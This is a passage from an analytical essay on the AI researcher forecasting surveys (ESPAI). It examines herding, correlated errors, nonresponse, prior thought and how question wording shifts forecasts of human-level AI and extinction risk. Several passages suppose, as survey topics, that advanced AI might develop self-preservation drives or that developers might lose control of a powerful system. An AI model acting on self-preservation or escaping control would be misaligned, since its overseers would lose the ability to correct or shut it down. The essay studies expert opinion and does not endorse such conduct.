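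The average improved because people whose first answers were further from the truth tended to revise them more, even after allowing for how far those answers were from their neighbours'. This moved the average towards the answers of the better-informed. In star-shaped networks, by contrast, everyone except the central person saw only that person's answer. The group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when that answer pulled the group towards the truth, but rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it pulled the group away. Choosing a reliable person for the centre would not have prevented this, because people who did well on one question were hardly more likely than others to do well on the next. *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) describes this centralisation as the key network property governing crowd wisdom.

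In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) re-analysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Equal influence worked better when the first estimates were spread fairly evenly around their centre, while concentrated influence worked better when they had a long tail of very high values, because it stopped a few wild guesses from dominating the average. A mathematical model in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) likewise implies that influence can help or harm, depending on how diverse and how accurate the group was to begin with.

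It is hard to say which of these experiments AI research resembles. HLMI forecasts have a long tail, with some respondents answering in centuries, so some concentration of influence might be useful. A few famous scientists and company heads get much of the public attention, which makes the field look more like a star network than a network of equals. If those people are wrong, thousands of private answers could contain their mistake. The benefit that Becker and colleagues found also depended on accurate people being less swayed by others. That is plausible when people estimate the number of sweets in a jar, but when they forecast an event that nobody has seen, those who are least swayed may simply have the strongest convictions.

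### Signs of independence in the ESPAI

The private links rule out direct copying during the survey, but respondents could still learn what others had said before. Grace and colleagues report that their invitation emails linked to past ESPAI surveys, which were well publicized and which many researchers had already taken. Anyone who followed the link to past surveys could look up the previous aggregate before answering. This is a weak version of the feedback in the Zurich experiment, and nobody knows how many respondents looked at the past results.

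If respondents did use it, they don't seem to have followed it closely. The Zurich students' estimates converged after they saw a few numbers, but forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) remain very far apart, which is decent evidence against imitation.

A wide spread of answers lowers the correlation between respondents' errors, but it is not evidence against common causes. Suppose that a shared error typically puts everyone out by 20 years, and that individual errors typically add or subtract another 40. The correlation is the shared variance divided by the total variance, 400/(400 + 1,600), or 0.2. If the individual errors are typically 80 years instead, the correlation falls to about 0.06. But with 1,714 respondents, the average is typically out by about 20 years in both cases, because averaging removes nearly all the noise that the extra disagreement adds.

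In 2023, the survey also asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Of these, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Herding would make respondents feel that they agree, but it would also make their forecasts similar, and the forecasts differ widely. Many of the 44% were probably mistaken about what their colleagues think, which would have made it difficult for them to follow a consensus. However, "not much" is vague, and someone who says 2040 may not see a colleague's 2060 as much of a disagreement.

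Respondents who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) about 11 years earlier than everyone else, and in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023, Asian-educated researchers expected it significantly sooner than those educated in North America. This gap is partly a sign of healthy diversity. If the truth lies between the two groups' forecasts, their errors will partly cancel when the organisers combine the forecasts.

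But the gap also shows that people within a group share errors. Both groups are forecasting the same event, so at least one group's date must be wrong by five and a half years or more. The 2023 HLMI forecasts included those of 624 people educated in Asia and 985 educated elsewhere, and in samples that large, individual errors should mostly have averaged out. The remaining error is shared by many people with a similar education, so surveying more of them would not remove it.

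### The thirteen-year shift

The year by which the aggregate forecast puts the chance of HLMI at 50% moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Over the next fourteen months it moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The four venues added in the 2023 survey don't explain the change, since authors from the old and new venues differed by only about three months in their HLMI forecasts. Chance doesn't explain it either, since the expected wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell by about 12 years among respondents who saw the fixed-probabilities format, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4.

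If the respondents' errors had been unrelated, two large samples answering the same question should have produced nearly the same average. Instead, something moved many people in the same direction. Grace and colleagues mention several possible causes from the period between the surveys, including the launch of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute's public letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, the Center for AI Safety's public statement on AI risk, and governments' first moves towards regulation. Whatever the cause, hundreds of people shared an error of at least six and a half years in at least one of the two dates.

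Respondents' views can move together without herding, however. Herding means changing your mind because others have changed theirs. Weather forecasters who all raise the chance of rain after seeing the same storm on the radar are instead responding sensibly to the same evidence. The survey doesn't show anyone's reasons, but the pattern of the changes gives some clues.

ChatGPT was evidence about language, so respondents who reacted sensibly should have changed their forecasts about language more than their forecasts about robots. To a large extent they did. The table shows how the expected wait for a 50% chance changed among respondents who saw the fixed-probabilities format. Because fourteen months had passed, a wait that shortened by about a year means that the expected date hardly changed.

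| Milestone | Change in the expected wait, 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|
| Fully automating the job of AI researcher | 21.8 years shorter |
| Writing a best-selling novel or story | 6.1 years shorter |
| Answering factual questions that have no settled answer | 5.0 years shorter |
| Folding laundry | 0.7 years shorter |
| Fully automating the job of truck driver | 0.1 years longer |
| Assembling LEGO from instructions | 0.4 years longer |

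A general change of mood should have brought the forecasts for laundry and LEGO forward as well. One result doesn't fit, because the expected wait for a two-legged robot that can beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres fell by 3.5 years, although a chatbot has no obvious bearing on running. But with more than thirty tasks to compare, one or two such results would turn up by chance.

Other features of the shift look less like careful updating. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of the tasks already seemed close in 2022, so their dates had less room to move, but the change for HLMI was larger even in proportion. The expected wait for HLMI fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24, while taking one year off a wait of five to ten years cuts it by only 10–20%. Researchers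 also knew about large language models well before ChatGPT, since OpenAI had published GPT-3 in 2020. Some may have been reacting to the sudden public excitement as much as to new facts about the technology.

Fear doesn't seem to have spread in the same way. If the public letters had alarmed researchers, the probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes should have risen. Instead the mean fell from 14% to 9%, the share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the median stayed at 5%. The mean for extremely good outcomes fell too, so respondents had become slightly less likely to expect either extreme. In 2023, 55% also said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. These figures make it hard to argue that the survey recorded widespread panic, but they don't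 show that the answers about risk were independent, because a shared reaction against the letters could also have lowered the mean.

The evidence suggests that most of the shift was a reasonable response to public events, with some excitement mixed in. But responding reasonably does little to make the researchers' errors independent, because if the lesson people drew from ChatGPT turns out to be misleading, everyone who drew it will be wrong in the same direction.

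### What it would take to measure the correlation

Nobody can calculate the correlation between respondents' errors from the HLMI answers alone, because a shared error of any size would leave the spread of the answers unchanged.

If HLMI arrived in 2035, for example, readers would learn that the date forecast in 2023 was twelve years too late, but not whether AI researchers usually err in the same direction or happened to do so once.

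Researchers could measure the correlation between respondents' errors if they had each person's forecasts on many resolved questions. For each question, they would calculate how far the average forecast missed and how widely individual forecasts spread around it. If the average typically missed by three years and individual forecasts typically differed from it by six, the correlation would be roughly 9/(9 + 36), or 0.2. The average of a sample of any size would then be no more accurate than the average of five independent forecasters.

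The ESPAI could provide some of this. It collected around 250 forecasts for each of its 39 tasks, and Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers, so the calculation becomes possible as machines master the tasks. However, the tasks would provide fewer than 39 independent tests, because a single advance in language models could make the forecast dates for a dozen of them too late. The correlation between respondents' errors on tasks such as folding laundry and writing songs might also understate the correlation for HLMI or extinction, where respondents have less specific evidence and probably rely more on the general outlook of their field.

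Following the same people over time would also help. The ESPAI's published comparisons between years are between whole samples, so they can't show whether a few people changed their minds a lot or nearly everyone changed a little. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), combined a new sample with a panel, a group of people surveyed more than once. Surveying a panel before and after an event like the launch of ChatGPT could show who changed their views, by how much, and whether people who followed the same news changed their views in similar ways.

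Organisers could also test for herding directly, without waiting for HLMI. The ESPAI already assigns different wordings at random, and it could just as easily show the previous aggregate to a random half of the respondents. If that half gave answers closer to the aggregate than the other half did, the organisers would know that past results influence new ones, and roughly by how much.

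## Who answers, and what information they hold

For an aggregate to be accurate, respondents must also hold different information relevant to the question. AI authors may well meet this condition when they forecast progress in their own specialities but fail it when they estimate the chance of extinction.

### Information, opinion and background

Two people hold different information when each knows something relevant that the other doesn't. A roboticist may have spent three years watching a mechanical hand fail to fold shirts, while a colleague has watched a language model's test scores double in a year. An average of their forecasts draws on both experiences. Soll told the Fuqua School of Business that guesses fall on both sides of the truth only when people use different information, have different training and approach the task differently.

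Differences of opinion are easier to observe than differences in information, but one may not reflect the other. Two researchers who have read the same ten papers might answer 1% and 20% because one of them is more cheerful, or understands "disempowerment" more narrowly. Averaging their answers balances their temperaments but adds no evidence. People with different information may also give the same answer. If two people with separate evidence both answer 5%, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two people who have read the same article, but the survey records the same pair of answers in both cases.

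Demographic variety is an even rougher clue, because people with different backgrounds often know different things, but not necessarily about the question at hand. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of citation counts or time in the field on forecasts of HLMI. In the five-outcome question, 58% of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those with 20 or more years in their field. The lower figure among veterans might reflect something they know, or only the outlook of an older generation. Veterans are in any case a small part of the sample, since the median respondent had worked in their area for five years.

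### The shared-information problem

When people have some information in common and some of their own, a plain average of their estimates gives too much weight to what they share. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, describe shared information as a common source of correlated errors. In one version of the model they use, everyone starts from the same prior belief and sees the same public signal, and each person also receives private signals.

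A simplified case shows why the average goes wrong. Suppose that a milestone is T years away, that the public evidence points to S years, and that each person also has one private clue. A sensible person combines the two and gives the public evidence a weight, w, that depends on how reliable it is compared with the clue. If the private clues err in different directions, their average comes close to T in a large crowd. The average forecast therefore approaches

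wS + (1 − w)T

and its error approaches w(S − T), however many people take part.

If the truth is 40 years and the public evidence points to 60, forecasters who give equal weight to that evidence and their own private clues will average about 50. Equal weighting is right for a person who has a single private clue and equally reliable public evidence. But an organiser who could see 100 such clues separately would give the public evidence only about 1% of the weight. It keeps half the weight in the plain average because all 100 people have already mixed it into their answers.

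Plain averaging can lose a lot of accuracy. If the public evidence and each forecaster's private clue typically miss by 20 years, the plain average of 100 forecasts typically misses by about 10 years, while an organiser who could see all the evidence separately would typically miss by about two. Palley and Soll devised a correction, but it requires respondents to estimate the others' average answer as well as give their own.

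If nobody has a private clue, w is 1 and the average forecast is S. A large survey would then average out people's misreadings of the public evidence but add no new evidence.

More public information can make a crowd's forecast less accurate. In *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, Da and Huang studied a website where users forecast companies' earnings, and tracked how much public information each user viewed beforehand. Users who viewed more gave less weight to their private information. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus became less accurate because it left out useful private information.

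This would count against sending survey respondents a briefing on AI risk before they answer, but only if they have private information that their answers might then leave out. People who forecast a company's earnings often have such information. A customer, for example, can see whether the company's shops are busy. The equivalent for human extinction is much less obvious, and a briefing on that subject might do more good than harm.

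### What a machine-learning author knows about catastrophe

AI authors have private information about progress in their own areas, and one part of the ESPAI draws on it directly. Grace and colleagues asked respondents which area they had worked in longest, for how long, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extending each person's reported progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years until the area reached human level. Each projection is based on progress the respondent saw firsthand, which differed from one respondent to another.

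The result is not far from the 24 years that the direct question gave for a 50% chance of HLMI, but it is only rough support for that forecast. A straight-line projection leaves out the speed-up in progress that most respondents reported over their careers. Machines could also reach human level in most research areas without being able to do every task.

An estimate of extinction risk has no such observations behind it. Making one requires a view on how capable AI systems will become, whether their developers can control them, whether companies will release them anyway, how governments will react, and whether a hostile system or its user could overpower everyone else. A paper at a leading conference is good evidence that its authors know about the likely capabilities of AI systems and perhaps part of what determines whether developers can control them.

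Other professions know more about the rest. Economists study how competition affects the care that companies take. Computer-security specialists know how often intruders get past good defences and how quickly defenders recover. Biologists know how hard it is to make and spread a dangerous virus. That matters because 73% of the 1,345 AI authors who rated a list of scenarios thought that AI helping dangerous groups to make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern, and presumably few of them had worked with a virus. Forecasters habitually ask how often similar things have happened before. Grace and colleagues say that decision-makers should combine their survey with other evidence, including comparisons with similar past events, economic models and the judgements of professional forecasters.

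People who know one part of a question well can still get the whole answer wrong if they know little about another part. Suppose the risk is the chance that developers lose control of a powerful system multiplied by the chance that nobody contains the damage. AI authors might be exactly right, on average, that the first is 20%. But if films and news stories have led them all to put the second at 50% when it is really 5%, their average answer will be 10% when the true figure is 1%. A shared underestimate would make the average too low, and surveying more AI authors would not fix either error.

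People may also see difficulty most clearly in the work they know. Respondents who received the questions about occupations each named one that they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Computer and mathematical work was the largest category, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. They may be right, but a survey of nurses or electricians would probably have produced a different order, and surveying more computer scientists would not reveal that difference.

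It is harder to say whether other specialists would change the headline figure. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute asked several kinds of expert how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report a median of 3% among AI experts and 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks. These groups were small, and the confidence interval for the AI experts ran from about 0.5% to 10%, so the two medians don't differ reliably. The median among superforecasters was much lower, at 0.38%.

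The two professions may have similar medians because they reached much the same conclusion from separate knowledge, which would be valuable confirmation, or because both had absorbed the same public arguments. Researchers can't tell which from a single number per person, even in a mixed panel such as the institute's later Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

### How much thought lies behind the 5%

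Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The five options ranged from "very little", which AI Impacts illustrated with "I can't remember thinking about this", to "a great deal", for people with a particular interest in the subject. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", and 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive.

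The median answer to the direct questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5% among people who had given the subject little or very little thought and 9% among those who had given it a lot or a great deal.

AI Impacts uses the first of these medians to answer the common suspicion that people who already fear AI are more likely to take the survey and so raise its results. People who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it. If worried volunteers had produced the 5% median, excluding everyone with even a moderate interest should have lowered it, but it stays at 5%.

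Suppose all of the 10.3% who had thought a great deal were worried volunteers who gave the highest answers in the survey. Without them, the median would be the answer at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which AI Impacts reports is still 5%. Worried volunteers therefore can't explain the median, but they could still have raised the mean, which is sensitive to a minority of very high answers.

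But the argument that supports the 5% as a report of opinion weakens it as an estimate. People who can't remember thinking about a subject have no private information about it, yet those who had thought little or not at all about this one gave the same median as the whole sample. One explanation is that many people write 5% when they believe something is unlikely but can't rule it out.

Two further facts fit that explanation. The five-outcome question was the only one in the survey that respondents couldn't skip. This prevented selective skipping, but it also meant that people with no view had to guess. The median for extremely bad outcomes also stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023, although forecasts of HLMI changed greatly. An estimate based on respondents' beliefs about the technology would probably have moved at least a little.

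The spread of answers is evidence against nearly everyone having used a default figure. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 42% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of less than 5%. People with varied hunches could produce a median of 5% without many of them using it as a default. The median was also higher among those who had thought more about the subject, which suggests that thinking about it makes some difference, though Grace and colleagues warn that people may think about it because they are already worried.

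Both readings are probably partly right. The 5% seems to be what a typical respondent believed, and many respondents had little to base their answer on. A report of a profession's opinion should include members who have never considered the question, but someone estimating the risk would want to give more weight to people who have studied it. That would also give more weight to those who studied it out of fear.

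The published figures on prior thought also contradict each other. In one table in Grace and colleagues' appendix, 71% of the people who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes a chance above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. The next table gives both groups a median of 5% for the same outcome. The tables can't both be right, because if 71% of a group answer above 10%, the group's median must be above 10%.

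The 71% also fits badly with the survey's totals. Together with the 34%, it implies that about 1,000 people in these two groups answered above 10%. Only about 1,030 of all 2,704 respondents gave 10% or more, so almost nobody among the remaining 970 could have given such an answer. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that Tom Adamczewski has written open-source code for analysing the published answers. Until someone recounts those answers, readers cannot tell which table is wrong and should not rely on the 71%. The 5% and 9% medians come from a separate passage about the direct extinction questions, and AI Impacts gives the same 5% elsewhere.

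### Familiarity with safety research

Asking people whether they know particular ideas is a stricter test than asking how much they have thought about the topic. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey in which 111 people, about two-thirds of them academics, rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Most people on the survey's mailing list had published at NeurIPS. The table shows how many respondents had never heard of an idea or had only heard of it.

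| Idea | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to evaluate and control systems that are more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
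| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Logistic regression | A basic method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent which variables in a probability model depend on each other | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data | 43% |

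In the detailed results, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The abstract mistakenly states that only 21% had "heard of" it.

These figures show that many AI experts haven't read much safety research, but the experts know more than the figures suggest. Empirical risk minimization describes what most machine-learning systems do in training, yet 43% hardly knew the term, so many of them must have used the idea without knowing its name. The same is true of some safety ideas. Although 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

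Field also found that opinions tend to cluster around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. People with the first view tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that experts overstate the catastrophic risks. People with the second view expect AI to have a drive to preserve itself and think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Those who saw AI as a tool were less familiar with safety research. For example, 41% of those who knew little about scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15% of those who knew more about it.

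The evidence is weak for Field's suggestion that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Part of this correlation may come from the ten or so safety researchers in the sample, who know the ideas and take the risks seriously. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject.

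An experiment within the survey bears on whether unfamiliarity causes scepticism. Field randomly assigned people to read a short passage, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Their opinions hardly changed, and Field found no statistically significant effect. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for scepticism, the warnings would probably have changed opinions somewhat. But a few minutes' reading gives people little familiarity with a subject, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey.

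The two camps can affect averages even if neither is better informed. Suppose everyone in the tool camp puts the risk at 1% and everyone in the agent camp puts it at 20%. If four-fifths of respondents belong to the tool camp, the mean is 4.8%. If three-fifths do, it is 8.6%. Real opinions are much less tidy, but the example shows how an aggregate can depend on the relative size of the two camps among those who reply.

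### The people who did not answer

The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%, which is ordinary for a survey of this kind, and about 15,700 of the people invited didn't take it. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, with an expected rate of about 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited. The University College London survey of AI researchers had a rate of 4%. A low rate distorts the results only if the decision to take part is correlated with the opinions that the survey measures.

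The organisers tried to weaken the link between interest in the topic and taking part. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot with two random groups of 1,003 addresses, in which only one group was offered payment. That group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers offered everyone $50. Payment enlarges the sample and also gives people who don't care about the topic a reason to take part. The organisers also sent an announcement in advance and at least four reminders.

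The vague invitation reduced another possible cause of bias, but it still carried names and affiliations that some recipients would connect with AI safety. In 2022 Grace had sent invitations with various logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Every combination of logos drew an initial response rate of 8–9%. Grace does not present this as a careful experiment, because other parts of the invitation varied too, but a strong effect of the logos would probably have been visible.

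Grace and colleagues then compared random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't, using public information about their careers. The table shows the largest differences in participation and what the survey found about each group's opinions.

| Group | Participation | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Median of 5% for extinction, the same as academics |
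| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited | 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% overall |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited | Those with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI earlier and gave a median of 10% for extinction |

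None of these imbalances could have moved the aggregate far. Women were only about a tenth of the people invited, and the shortage of respondents from Asia would have made the survey's answers slightly less alarming. The shortage of people from industry may matter more because of the information it leaves out than because of any bias it introduces. Researchers inside AI companies see systems before anyone else does, so they probably hold some of the most useful private information about what is coming.

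But a comparison of careers can't show differences of opinion between people with similar careers. A professor who thinks the future of AI is important may answer, while another of the same age, nationality and citation count may ignore the email because such speculation seems silly. A few people, including the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, refuse on principle. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link for explaining why they had declined. Only 12 used it, and two said they wanted to prevent harm they expected from such research. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are far too few to measure how common principled refusal is.

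AI Impacts does have a firm reply to the related charge that sceptics started the survey and then gave up. About 95% of the people who answered anything reached the end, and roughly 95% of those answered the extinction question. AI Impacts calculates that if everyone whose answer is missing was among the least worried, the true median would sit at about the 47.5th percentile of the recorded answers for the five-outcome question and the 45th for the extinction questions. The answer at both percentiles is 5%, the same as the recorded median.

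The same worst-case assumption would change the result if it were applied to another 492 people, who opened the survey and answered nothing. If all of them had stayed and given extremely bad outcomes a probability below 5%, the share answering 5% or more would have fallen from 58% to about 49%, and the median would have fallen just below 5%. This is very unlikely, since those people could see at most three pages, only the third of which mentioned extinction, and many probably left before reaching it. Still, the bound holds only for people who answered at least one question.

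Far more people never opened the survey. Among respondents, 42% gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance. If slightly more than 51% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. That share is only nine percentage points higher than among respondents, and differences of this size exist within the survey, since 52% of respondents with at least 20 years in their field answered below 5%.

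Such a gap wouldn't overturn the survey. The median would probably fall to between 2% and 4%, and even if every non-respondent had answered 0%, about 1,000 published AI authors would still have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. But the exact median of 5% depends on an assumption about non-respondents that nobody has tested directly. AI Impacts suggests testing it by offering some people much more than $50. If the larger payment brought in people who would otherwise have declined, and their answers matched the rest, there would be much less reason to worry about those who still didn't respond.

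### A crowd of safety leaders

A survey from February 2026 shows how much the choice of crowd can matter. The respondents attended the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on AI safety and on reducing other threats to humanity's future. Among the 59 attendees who agreed to make their answers public, the median probability given for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%.

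The nearest ESPAI question was about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from AI within the next 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. The comparison is loose because the summit's question covered every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, and didn't require the disempowerment to be severe. Some attendees said they could imagine a permanent loss of human control that wasn't a disaster. The summit's survey also came more than two years later, after a great deal of progress in AI. These differences probably account for part of the gap, but not all of it.

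Safety leaders have surely thought about AI risk more than most AI authors, which is a reason to give their answers more weight. But their conclusions also influenced their choice of career. Someone who studies AI risk and decides it is negligible will usually work on something else, so a meeting of safety leaders will include few people who studied the arguments and found them unconvincing. The same selection affects AI authors more mildly, since someone who thought AI research was likely to end in catastrophe might choose not to do it.

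The attendees also share a lot of information. They read many of the same writers, and before the meeting the organisers circulated memos by prominent people in the field. One critic complained that this created an echo chamber, in which people read an argument and then answered a survey about it. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading much of the material. The critic was mainly concerned with how attendees wanted to divide money and effort among risks, but shared reading could also affect their risk estimates.

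Pooling the two groups would not settle which is closer to the truth. If every person counts equally, the AI authors far outnumber the 59 safety leaders and the median stays at about 5%. If the organiser gives the two groups' medians equal weight, the result is 15%. The pooled estimate therefore depends more on whose knowledge the organiser trusts than on what the respondents know.

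## How wording changes the timeline forecasts

Even a varied and well-informed crowd will give a poor average if the question pushes everyone's answers in the same direction. The ESPAI is a good test of this because its organisers put the same question to randomly chosen groups in different words. For human-level AI, they vary whether people answer with a year or a probability, and whether the question is about tasks or occupations. In 2023, each change shifted the forecast date by more than the HLMI forecast had moved since 2016.

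### A year or a probability

Someone with a settled view of the future should give matching answers in the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years formats. If they think the chance of HLMI will reach 50% in 20 years, they should answer "20" when asked how many years it will take to reach 50%, and "50%" when asked for the chance within 20 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) calls the two formats logically equivalent, except that they pick out different points on a person's forecast, but reports that respondents did not treat them as equivalent.

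In 2023, the 875 people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, while the 837 who answered in the fixed-years format gave a 50% chance by 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Chance is very unlikely to produce a 17-year gap between random groups of this size, and the fixed-years format also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022.

The organisers fit a curve to each person's three answers before averaging, so the curve fitting could in principle have caused the gap. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, also found the gap in the raw answers. The table shows the median answers from 2023.

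| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

For HLMI, the median respondent put the 50% date 20 years away in one format and 40 years away in the other. (The 40-year question is a slip from the 2016 questionnaire, which should have said 50. The organisers kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

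The effect also appears with nearer, more familiar milestones. For the job of retail salesperson, the median answer in the fixed-years format was a 50% chance of automation by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of respondents expected the chance to reach 50% by then. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the same pattern outside AI research, among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay.

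Nobody has established why the two formats produce different forecasts, but the raw answers suggest one possible reason. Asking when the chance of HLMI will reach 90%, as the fixed-probabilities format does, assumes that it will. Respondents who doubt this have to write "never". The organisers recorded "never" as 100 million years, and the mean answer for a 90% chance was about 457,000 years, which implies that only about one respondent in 200 wrote it. In the fixed-years format, doubters can enter a small percentage, and at least 15% of respondents gave HLMI a chance of 10% or less within 40 years. If this is the reason, the fixed-probabilities format hides doubt and produces dates that are earlier than respondents' actual views would support.

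The distortion could equally be in the other format. When given three dates, people with no firm view may start with a low percentage and raise it in even steps, whatever the dates are. The median answers for HLMI, 10%, 30% and 50%, look a little like this pattern. The organisers could test this by asking some respondents about 20, 40 and 80 years. If the percentages hardly changed, people would be responding more to the question's layout than to the dates.

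Grace and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no clear guidance on which format gives more accurate predictions. They still didn't know after the 2023 round, so they gave the two formats equal weight. That is reasonable when neither is known to be better, but it makes the headline date of 2047 depend partly on how the organisers divided the sample. If they had given three-quarters of respondents the fixed-years format and counted everyone equally, the same opinions would have produced a later date.

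Surveys before 2016 generally asked about HLMI dates using only fixed probabilities, so part of any difference between their dates and the ESPAI's comes from the question format. Comparisons between ESPAI rounds are safer, because each round used the same mixture of formats. The forecast became earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, since even the 2023 fixed-years group's forecast of 34 years was shorter than the 2022 combined forecast of 37 years.

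### All tasks or all occupations

The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL is much larger. HLMI requires machines that can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", while FAOL requires that "all occupations are fully automatable". Both questions include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
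|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for FAOL moved 26 years later. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that, in the first round's fixed-years answers, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, a thousand times lower.

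Respondents also expect HLMI decades before FAOL, although, as AI Impacts points out, HLMI can't logically come first. An occupation such as surgery is either one complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) can also do every occupation (FAOL). The reverse may not hold, because some tasks aren't part of any job.

Because FAOL can't arrive after HLMI, the larger of the two forecast errors must be at least half the gap between the dates, even if the two terms don't mean the same thing. If the HLMI forecast is exactly right and HLMI arrives in 2047, FAOL must have arrived by then too, at least 69 years before its forecast date. If the FAOL forecast is exactly right, HLMI can't arrive before 2116, at least 69 years after its forecast date. For any dates in between, the two errors still add up to at least 69 years, so at least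 one forecast is wrong by 34.5 years or more. This bound can fail only if respondents read the definitions differently from how the organisers wrote them, in which case the published dates are forecasts of something else.

### Why the occupations question gives later dates

The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in more than wording. If they described the same event and only the words differed, the gap between the forecasts would be a framing effect, and at least one of the aggregates would reflect how the organisers asked. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the questionnaire for that round, has a separate block for each question, and only the HLMI block tells respondents to assume that science will continue without major disruption. The FAOL block first asks when machines could take over from truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asks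 respondents to name an occupation they think will be among the last to go, and to forecast that too, before it asks about all occupations. Random assignment shows that these differences together change the answers, but it can't show which of them is responsible.

The instruction about disruption is the least likely cause. In Adamczewski's reproduction of the organisers' method, the chance of FAOL reaches 20% in 2051. By then, the chance of HLMI is above 50% if science continues undisturbed. Since FAOL should come no later than HLMI, its chance by 2051 must be at least 50% times the chance that science continues undisturbed. For the result to be as low as 20%, that second chance could be no higher than about 40%, so AI researchers would have to think that something will probably disrupt scientific progress by the middle of the century. They would also have to think of this unprompted, since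 the people asked about FAOL never saw the instruction.

A real difference in meaning is more plausible. Grace and colleagues suggest, based on testing the questions, that some people may think of occupations but not tasks as including physical work. That would explain a later date for FAOL if respondents expect robots to lag behind software. However, difficulty with physical work can't fully explain the later date, because respondents expected AI researchers, who work at desks, to be automated later than surgeons. They also expected machines to fold laundry within ten years and to install the wiring in a new house in 17, both before HLMI.

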